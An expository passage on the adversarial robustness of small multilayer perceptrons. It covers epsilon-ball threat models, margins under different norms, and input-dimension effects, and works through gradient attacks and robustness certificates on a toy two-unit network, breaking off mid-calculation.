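# Adversarial robustness of small multilayer perceptrons: the effects of architecture and of the ε-ball threat model

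## What it means for a small network to be robust within ε

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly, even if they chose the change to cause a mistake. Neural networks that do very well on ordinary test data often lack it. A network that reads 98% of handwritten digits correctly can misread nearly all of them after a small, well-chosen change to every pixel. How large a change a network withstands depends on its shape, its training, and what counts as slight. Researchers have studied these dependencies closely in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network.

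### The network

An MLP passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Every layer but the last then applies a nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number separately. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers are "fully connected" because every unit receives every number from the previous layer.

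MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, makes a convenient example. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so it amounts to a point x in a space of d = 784 dimensions. A 784-100-10 network for this task has one hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs, one score per digit:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  s = W₂h + b₂,  f(x) = the digit with the highest score in s.

The matrix W₁ has 78,400 entries and W₂ has 1,000. Adding the 110 biases gives P = 79,510 parameters, more than the n = 60,000 training images. A network of width m, meaning m hidden units, has 795m + 10 parameters, nearly all of them in W₁. Depth is the number of hidden layers. Papers that say "two-layer network" are usually counting weight matrices, and mean a network with one hidden layer like this one.

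### The ball, the margin and robust accuracy

The ε-ball around an input x contains every point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Robustness has no fixed meaning without a norm and a radius, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats both as part of its definition. Image experiments usually also require x′ to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This condition matters on MNIST because, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), most of the misclassified points near MNIST images lie in a thin region between the network's decision boundary and the edge of the valid pixel range.

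A network is ε-robust at an input x with true label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball. Any x′ in the ball with f(x′) ≠ y is an adversarial example. The margin of a correctly classified input is the distance to the nearest point that gets another label:

margin(x) = inf { ‖x − z‖ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }.

A network is ε-robust at an input if its margin there, the distance from the input to the decision boundary, exceeds ε. For a linear classifier that classifies by the sign of w·x + b, the ℓ2 margin is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. An MLP has no such formula because its decision boundary bends, and computing its exact margin is computationally hard in general.

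Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the network is ε-robust. Robust risk, or robust error, is the probability that a new input has at least one misclassified point in its ε-ball. Some papers instead report the average margin, which *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) calls class stability. The average margin can rise without changing robust accuracy at a given ε, for example when a few inputs that were already ε-robust end up much farther from the boundary.

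Every input lies in its own ball. A network that is wrong at x is therefore not robust at x for any radius, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. It also can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error,

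where the boundary error is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within ε of the decision boundary. A network with 98% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a natural error of 2% and a boundary error of 38%.

### Correct throughout the ball, or merely constant

The identity also shows why an unchanging prediction is not enough for robustness. If W₂ is zero in the 784-100-10 network and the digit 1 has the largest output bias, the network answers "1" to every image. No perturbation of any size changes its prediction, so its boundary error is zero, but it is right only about one time in ten. Its robust accuracy is therefore also about 10%, while a score based only on whether predictions change would be perfect.

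*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of robustness by whether they compare f(x′) with the network's own prediction at x, the true label of x, or the true label of x′. The definition of ε-robustness above uses the true label of x. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes this definition as the most widely used in the literature and calls it "constant in the ball", although it requires the prediction to match the true label of x throughout the ball, not just to be constant. Other papers, such as *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), define robustness at x as a constant prediction in the ball, then count x as a failure if the network is either inaccurate or not robust there. This gives the same robust accuracy, since a prediction that is correct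 at x and constant in the ball is correct everywhere in it.

Comparing with the true label of x′ would be more principled, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) argue for it in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They point out that even a perfect classifier can fail the usual definition. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the right answer, so a classifier that is correct on every string has a robust risk of 1 as soon as the ball allows one flip. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the true label alternates every ε. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 and a robust error of 100%, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

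The principled definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody has true labels for perturbed points, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. Diochnos and colleagues show that the definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original input and the true label does not change within the ball. The second condition is reasonable for digits when ε is small enough, but it fails at larger radii. For example, a model that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying is unaffected by changes of up to roughly 0.5 per pixel. Yet *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) exhibits pairs of images within that range that people label differently but that become identical after rounding, so the model must misclassify at least one image in each pair.

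The data limit how large ε can be. If two points with different labels are 2ε or less apart, their balls share a point, and no classifier can give that point both labels. The separation of the data set is the smallest distance between two differently labelled points, and the robustness ratio ρ is ε divided by half the separation. Full robustness on the data is possible only if ρ is below 1.

### How the problem came to light

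Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the modern study of adversarial robustness with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), although work on evading spam filters had raised similar concerns earlier. They used a numerical optimizer to look for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong label, and small MLPs were among the first networks they tested. One of these, a 784-100-100-10 network with a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation function, had a test error of 1.64%. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, an ℓ2 length of about 1.6) were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, caused an error rate of only 5%. Almost every image therefore had misclassified points close to it, but random noise rarely reached them.

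Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. If every pixel of the input to a linear unit w·x moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output changes by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε times d times the average weight size. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. ReLU networks are linear within each of many regions of the input space, so much the same arithmetic should apply to them locally. This reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the gradient of the training loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a linear softmax classifier an error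 rate of 99.9% and a network of maxout units (another piecewise linear activation) 89.4%. The success of this single step is good evidence that local linearity is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it doesn't show how the network's shape affects that vulnerability.

### The case for small MLPs as a testbed, and the case against

An MLP has few design choices, and an experimenter can change one while holding the others fixed. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), widening MNIST networks with two equal hidden layers from 32 to 160 units per layer raises the parameter count from 26,506 to 152,970, but test accuracy rises only from 95.3% to 96.9% (one training run per width). Clean accuracy would therefore be unlikely to explain a sharp difference in robustness between two such networks. Von Berg and colleagues vary width from 128 to 2,048 at depths of both 4 and 8, so the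 effects of width and depth can be separated. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) compares MLPs with one to five hidden layers, but it changes width along with depth, from a single hidden layer of 64 units to five layers of 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64. On MNIST the deepest network has 199,178 parameters and the shallowest has 50,890, so any difference between them could come from size as easily as from depth.

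Small networks take little enough compute to train in bulk, which matters because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can differ in robustness. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 copies of a 784-128-64-10 network: three kinds of adversarial training at five radii, plus ordinary training, each from three random seeds. They chose fully connected layers so that built-in image-processing structure would not affect the results. Small networks are also easier to verify. For a network whose internal values are all binary, *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) encodes robustness at an MNIST image as a logical formula of about five million clauses, which a solver can sometimes settle.

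*Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) points out that deep learning theorists have mainly studied MLPs because MLPs are mathematically simple. An experiment on small MLPs can therefore check a theorem on the kind of network the theorem describes.

MNIST is a relatively easy test of robustness. Over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding the inputs of an ordinarily trained convolutional network made it about as robust in ℓ∞ as a well-known adversarially trained one. Few other image sets allow this shortcut. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared the same architectures, including a fully connected one, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. At every stage of training examined, the fully connected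 networks trained on MNIST were more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10. Still, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues judged robustness on MNIST to be far from solved.

On photographs, a small MLP can have low accuracy even without an attack. Bachmann and colleagues trained a plain MLP of depth 6 and width 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and got 54.2% test accuracy, against 93.2% for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network trained with data augmentation (random flips, crops and blends of the images). That MLP's robust accuracy cannot exceed 54.2% at any radius, which leaves little room for differences between architectures to show. Augmentation and a wider internal layer raised test accuracy to 75.4%, and pre-training on some 12 million other images raised it to about 95%, but by then the network was no longer small.

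A convolution is a fully connected layer with most weights fixed at zero and the rest shared, so a large enough MLP can represent whatever a stack of convolutions can. But the two train differently. Bachmann and colleagues found that MLPs mostly behave like modern architectures as they grow, with some exceptions. For example, larger training batches helped MLPs generalize but did not help convolutional networks in the same way. A finding about which solution gradient descent reaches in a small MLP is therefore weak evidence about a large convolutional network or a transformer.

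### Existence, training, measurement

"Wider networks are more robust" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The claim that a small network is robust within ε may mean that, for a given shape and data set, some choice of weights makes the network ε-robust. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any function, including one that stays constant near each training point, which a linear model cannot do. The approximation theorem they cite does not give the number of units needed, which might be far more than 100.

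A claim that a small network is robust within ε may be about training, meaning that a particular procedure finds weights that make the network robust. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" stresses that the approximation theorem does not guarantee this. Ordinary training did not find such weights for the paper's maxout network, which had an error of 89.4% under attack. Adversarial training, which adds the attacked images to the training data, reduced the error to 17.9% in a version with 1,600 units per layer instead of the original 240. Training on random changes of ±ε to each pixel left the error at 86.2%.

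A robustness claim may instead be about a measured number, which raises the question of whether to trust the measurement. The 17.9% is the error under a single-step attack. An attack that finds a misclassified point proves the network non-robust there, but an attack that fails to find one doesn't rule out others elsewhere in the ball, so the true robust error is at least 17.9% and could be much higher. Only a certificate, a proof that the ball contains no misclassified point, can bound the error from above. Even simple attacks can give very different results. Ismalej and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks with two single-step attacks at the same nominal ε, and accuracy fell by 0.232 under one and by 0.055 under the other. Both attacks stay inside the same ℓ∞ ball, but the stronger one moves every pixel by the full ε, while the weaker one scales the gradient so that only the pixel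 with the largest gradient entry moves that far. A training method that raises reported robust accuracy may have moved the decision boundary away from the data, or may only have made one attack fail, and it takes a stronger attack or a certificate to tell which.

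## How the norm, the radius and the input dimension set the difficulty

The formula for the ℓ2 margin of a linear classifier has counterparts for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, so the classifier's robustness under each of these norms can be computed directly, without an attack or a certificate. The same formulas apply to a ReLU network as long as the perturbation stays within the linear region around the input.

### The margin of a linear classifier

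Suppose a classifier answers by the sign of the score w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it can flip the answer only if it moves the score by at least |w·x + b|. How far an attacker can move the score depends on the budget:

- With an ℓ2 budget of r, the best move is straight along w or against it, which changes the score by r‖w‖₂.
- With an ℓ∞ budget of r, every pixel can move by r in the harmful direction, and the score changes by r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).
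- With an ℓ1 budget of r, it is best to spend everything on the pixel with the largest weight, for a change of r·max|wᵢ|.

In each case the change is r times a norm of w, which mathematicians call the dual of the norm that defines the ball. Hölder's inequality, which Zhao uses to prove the general case, rules out anything better. It follows that

margin(x) = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

The differences are easy to see in a classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1. The last column assumes d = 784, as for MNIST, and an input with a score of 28.

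| Norm of the ball | Dual norm of w | Margin with ±1 weights | Margin at d = 784, score 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √d | score / √d | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | d | score / d | 0.036 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | score | 28 |

Moving every pixel by 1/28 in the direction that lowers the score attains all three margins. A classifier that uses only one pixel, with a weight of 28 on it and zero on the rest, has a margin of 1 in every norm on an input that also has a score of 28. The two classifiers have the same margin in ℓ2, but the single-pixel classifier's margin is 28 times the other's in ℓ∞ and 1/28 of it in ℓ1. Changing the norm can therefore reverse which of two networks is more robust.

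### Converting between balls

For any perturbation in d dimensions,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

On MNIST, √d is 28, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a cube whose faces are 0.1 from the center and whose corners are 2.8 away in ℓ2 distance. A proof of robustness in the ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8 therefore covers the whole cube, while a proof for the cube covers only the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proposes the rule ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p) for choosing comparable radii, where d is the input dimension and p is the order of the norm. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 then corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 2.8 and an ℓ1 radius of 78.4. In the paper's experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training gave nearly the same results with radii rescaled this way, and training against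 one norm seemed to protect against the other too.

The rule suits perturbations spread evenly over the pixels but can mislead for concentrated ones. Blacking out ten fully bright pixels has a size of 1 in ℓ∞, about 3.2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes this change by a wide margin, and the ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8 only just excludes it. The ℓ1 ball of radius 78.4 allows blacking out 78 bright pixels, a large part of a typical digit.

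### How large the radius can be

The distance between examples with different labels limits how large ε can be. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in ℓ∞ with an exact nearest-neighbor search. The closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so no classifier can be fully robust on the training set at a radius above about 0.37. On CIFAR-10 the separation is 0.212 and the limit is about 0.11. At the radii they list as typical, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10, the robustness ratio ρ is 0.27 and 0.29. Because the separation is a minimum, a single wrong label can make it misleadingly small. In a set of house-number photographs, one image appeared twice with conflicting labels, and Yang and colleagues had to remove three of 73,257 examples to get a meaningful figure.

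Below the ceiling, a robust classifier always exists. Let r be half the separation, and give each point the label of its nearest data point. If an attacker moves a data point by less than r, it is still closer to where it started than to any data point with another label, so its label does not change. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for distributions whose classes are at least 2r apart. They caution that separation measured on a finite data set does not guarantee separation of the underlying distribution.

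This argument does not cover small networks, since a nearest-neighbor rule has to store every training image. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives a network version with one hidden unit per training point, but each unit computes an ℓ∞ distance instead of a weighted sum, so the network is not an ordinary MLP. For ordinary networks, the size needed for robustness depends on both ρ and the amount of data.

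The best training radius can be well above or below the limit set by class separation, so an experimenter can't use that limit to choose one. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) compared training radii with this limit. The best overall accuracy came at about twice the limit on two-dimensional data and at less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

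At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform gray image, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and are all within 0.5 of the midpoint. A classifier can give that gray image only one label, so it fails on all images of the other nine digits. Its robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore at most about 11%, the share of the most common digit. In ℓ2, the same limit applies by a radius of 14, which is 0.5 × √784 for an image of 784 pixels.

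In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to confirm that accuracy under attack falls to random guessing when the allowed distortion is large. If a network's reported accuracy on MNIST is 40% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that must exist.

### Why input gradients grow with the number of pixels

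The ±1 classifier has an ℓ∞ margin of score/d, which suggests, as Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned, that vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of pixels. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the weights in real networks do not stay the same size as the input grows. Standard initialization draws each weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. A typical first-layer weight is therefore about 1/√d.

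For a single linear unit with d inputs, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε therefore changes the output by about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d.

The output changes by about 28ε for 28 × 28 pixel inputs and by about 56ε for 56 × 56 pixel inputs, although its size is about the same in both cases. Vulnerability grows with the input dimension d, but in proportion to √d instead of d.

The same result holds in other norms. To first order, an attack of radius ε_p raises the loss by ε_p times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. If the gradient's entries have typical size g, this dual norm is about d^(1/q) · g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p), the increase is about ε∞ · d · g for every p. To keep vulnerability constant as the input dimension d grows, g would have to shrink like 1/d, but under standard initialization it shrinks only like 1/√d.

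Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this carries over to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth at initialization. They assume that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to each neuron, and that the ReLU outputs zero for half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Wider layers create more paths but have smaller weights, and these effects cancel, so the scaling depends only on d and not on hidden width or depth. The result is an order-of-magnitude statement, so width and depth could still change the gradient by constant factors.

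To test whether the prediction holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, then trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth, and accuracy barely fell until roughly the point where the dependence on dimension had nearly vanished.

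Copying pixels does not make the task harder. The ℓ∞ separation stays the same, and a network that averaged each block of copies back into one pixel would be as robust as a network for the original images. Equally robust networks therefore existed at every image size, but ordinary training did not find them. The experiment used convolutional networks, so the result is only suggestive for trained MLPs. Gradient size also does not determine the margin, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary. In these experiments, though, networks with larger average gradients were consistently more vulnerable.

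### Two concentric spheres

The geometry of high-dimensional data could also make classifiers less robust. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. An obvious solution is to check whether the input's length exceeds 1.15, and this rule is ε-robust in ℓ2 for every ε below 0.15.

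An MLP with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units, trained on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million fresh random points. An attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so that the true label could not change, still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors after training, which doesn't prove that there were none.

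Gilmer and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that holds for any classifier. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. The average distance to the nearest error is largest when all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole. In high dimension, however, almost all of a sphere lies close to its equator, because each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d. Even a small cap must therefore come down nearly to the equator. This gives approximately

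average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% caps the average distance at about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate below two in a million. At one error in ten million the cap is about 0.23, not far above the 0.18 that the attack measured.

Width and depth do not appear in the theorem, and in the experiments they hardly affected the relation between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. The researchers trained 60 networks of three kinds: the original MLP, an MLP with eight hidden layers of 2,000 units, and a network with one hidden layer and the activation function z². Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the largest possible for that rate. On this task, therefore, changing the architecture could substantially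 improve robustness only by reducing the error rate.

The z² network also shows that training can fail to find a robust solution even when the network can represent one. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and the network is perfect if and only if 500 numbers that describe the ellipsoid's shape all lie between 1/1.3² and 1. With 1,000 hidden units and 50 million training points, training found a perfect solution. With one million training points, it found a network that had most of the 500 numbers out of range (325 according to the text of the paper, 394 according to a caption) but made no errors on 20 million random points, because the deviations average out on a typical input. When the researchers started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss at the expense of the worst case. *A Spectral View of Adversarially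 Robust Features* (2018) uses a different procedure that does produce a robust classifier for the spheres, constructing it from the pattern of distances between data points.

Much of this may not apply to images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that such results assume data spread evenly over many dimensions, whereas neighboring pixels become more correlated as resolution rises, which should help a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues found evidence for a similar reservation on MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The network's error rate did not force its errors to be that close, so there is room to improve robustness on MNIST without first reducing ordinary error.

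### Random noise and chosen perturbations

The network on the spheres passed 20 million random tests, but a directed search still found errors. Szegedy and colleagues had seen much the same in small MLPs, where noise several times larger than the adversarial changes did little harm. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a flat decision boundary is enough to produce this contrast between random and adversarial changes.

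Suppose an input lies at ℓ2 distance ε from a flat boundary. An attacker crosses it by moving ε in the one direction that leads straight there. Random noise of length δ spreads over all d dimensions, and only about δ/√d of it points along that direction. On MNIST this is 1/28 of its length, so noise has to be tens of times longer than the margin before it crosses regularly. For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ, Sutton and colleagues prove that

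probability of crossing ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

With d = 784, the bound is about six in 100 million when the noise is five times as long as the margin, and about 1% when it is ten times as long.

They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of clothing, with convolutional networks that each distinguished two kinds of item. Median test accuracy was 99.4%, and an attack succeeded on 53% of test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of the successful attack's length. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 0.09% of the images at twice the length, 13% at five times and 57% at ten times.

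The flat-boundary model predicts almost no failures from noise at five times the adversarial length and nearly universal failure at ten times, so it is only a rough guide to real networks. Some boundaries presumably bend, and the attack may have missed closer errors. But noise at twice the adversarial length was almost harmless, which agrees with the model's central prediction.

Nearly all inputs can lie close to the decision boundary even when a classifier is highly accurate. Sutton and colleagues also analyze two classes spread over overlapping balls of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the centers. If the data are uniform, d = 784 and each center is 0.2 from the boundary, their bounds put the error rate below one in ten million. The same bounds imply that all but a similarly small share of inputs are within 0.4 of the boundary.

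In ℓ∞, if every pixel changes by ε in a random direction, the noise has ℓ2 length ε√d, which grows with the number of pixels d. But it moves the input only about ε toward a flat boundary, whatever the dimension. If the attacker chooses the directions, the noise can move the input as far as ε√d toward the boundary, or 28ε on MNIST.

Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A failure that rare may not matter under natural noise, but it does matter if someone is searching for it. The gap between random and adversarial changes also appears outside norm balls. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) attacked image classifiers with changes such as simulated snow, and found that random snow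 had little effect while lighter snow with optimized flakes caused confident mistakes.

### What the ball leaves out and what it wrongly includes

An ε-ball is a crude model of which changes look small to a person. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle but is a large change in any of these norms. On MNIST, such a shift can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white, a change of nearly 1 in ℓ∞, so a network that is robust at a radius of 0.3 can still fail on the shifted digit. Small rotations cause the same problem.

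Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously different. A larger radius does not fix this, because the ball grows in every direction at once. An ℓ2 ball of radius 3.2 around a handwritten 7 contains the digit with a faint haze over every pixel, which anyone can still read. It also contains the digit with ten bright pixels of its crossbar missing, which some readers would call a 1. A network that answers "7" throughout the ball counts as robust, even if that answer is wrong for some of the images. This can happen even when ρ is below 1.

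Gilmer, Adams and colleagues also doubt that the ball describes real attackers. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who writes malware can change it freely as long as it still works. They had found no real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which becomes easier if a defense gains robustness in the ball by raising clean error. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagreed with that last point. He argued that the error rate on a standard test set may be a poor measure of security, which depends more on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it.

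Carlini and colleagues, who again include Goodfellow, accept that the ball is "highly limited" and does not match real threats, but they defend it as a well-defined test. A claim of robustness is hard to refute if it doesn't state which changes are allowed, whereas a single counterexample disproves "no error within ℓ∞ distance 0.1 of this image". They agree that robustness in the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, and recommend also testing general-purpose image defenses on rotations and translations. But they consider it almost certain that a network that fails inside the ball will also fail against realistic attackers. That inference is strongest when the attacker controls every pixel and the radius is too small to change the true label, because a more capable attacker could make the same small change.

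## Measuring the robustness of a small network exactly and approximately

There is no formula for an MLP's margin, so researchers usually bound it from above by the distance at which an attack succeeds and from below by the largest radius that a certificate covers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes training in the same terms, with the loss at the point an attack finds as a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball and the loss computed from guaranteed limits on the outputs as an upper bound. When the bounds are far apart, only exact verification can determine where the true value lies between them.

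A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. While z₁ and z₂ both stay positive, f(x) simplifies to 2x₂, and the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 0, at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from the input. The only other points with a score of zero or less are those where the first unit is off. That requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible within 1.5 of the input. The ℓ∞ margin is therefore exactly 1.

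### Attacks that follow the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST, makes the best ℓ∞ move against a linear approximation of the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

followed by clipping to the valid pixel range. It costs one pass forward through the network and one backward.

In the example, the gradient of f at (2, 1) is (0, 2), so the loss rises as x₂ falls and does not depend on x₁. With ε = 1.2, FGSM moves the input to (2, −0.2), where the score is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4. The attack succeeds at any radius just above 1, which is the exact margin. FGSM finds this margin here because the network is linear from the input to the nearest part of the boundary.

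Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same step on a smaller scale:

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Move every coordinate by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any coordinate that has left the ball back to the edge, and return to step 2.

Suppose PGD starts at (1, 2) in the ball of radius 1.2, with a step of 0.3. The second unit is off there, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the first step lowers both coordinates. This moves x₁ to 0.7, outside the ball, and the projection returns it to 0.8. After that, only x₂ falls. When x₂ drops below 0.8, the second unit switches on and the gradient changes to (0, 2). After seven steps the point is (0.8, −0.1), with a score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a boundary that bends, which FGSM cannot.

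Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that an attack run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, meaning the region from which the steps lead to that example. More random starts improve the odds that at least one run succeeds.

### Bounds that hold for the whole ball

The simplest certificate comes from interval arithmetic, which starts with the range of every input and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer, through to the output. If the inputs to a layer can vary by r₁, r₂, … around their midpoints, a unit with weights w₁, w₂, … can vary by |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … around its own midpoint. Applying ReLU to both ends of that range gives the range of the unit's output.

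For the example network and a radius ε of at most 0.5,

- z₁ lies between 3 − 2ε and 3 + 2ε,
- z₂ lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε,
- f is therefore at least (3 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 2 − 4ε.

This is positive only for ε below 0.5, so interval bounds certify half of the true margin. The calculation is pessimistic because it combines the first unit's minimum, which requires x₁ to fall, with the second unit's maximum, which requires x₁ to rise, and these cannot both happen. Interval bounds ignore how each layer's inputs depend on one another, so they usually become looser as the network gets deeper.

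A Lipschitz constant gives another certificate that takes little compute. Each layer of the example network can magnify an ℓ∞ change by at most 2, so the whole network can magnify it by at most 4, and a score of 2 cannot reach zero within a radius of 2/4 = 0.5. The network's actual Lipschitz constant is 2, which would give the exact margin of 1. Multiplying the layers' constants underestimates the margin by a factor of two here, and the error can compound with each additional layer.

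Linear relaxation keeps more of the dependence between units. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, call their version Fast-Lin. It begins with a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's input z. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and passes z through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. In the remaining case the unit is "unstable", and Fast-Lin traps its output between two parallel lines:

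u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The procedure replaces each unstable unit with one of these lines, chosen according to the sign of the weight that follows. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true score. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives this function's minimum over the ball in any of the three norms. The procedure bounds the first layer, uses the result to bound the second, and so on. A binary search then finds the largest radius at which the final bound is positive.

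At ε = 0.8, the first unit of the example network is always on, but z₂ ranges from −0.6 to 2.6. The slope u/(u − l) is 2.6/3.2 = 0.8125, so

f(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.6) = 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.4875.

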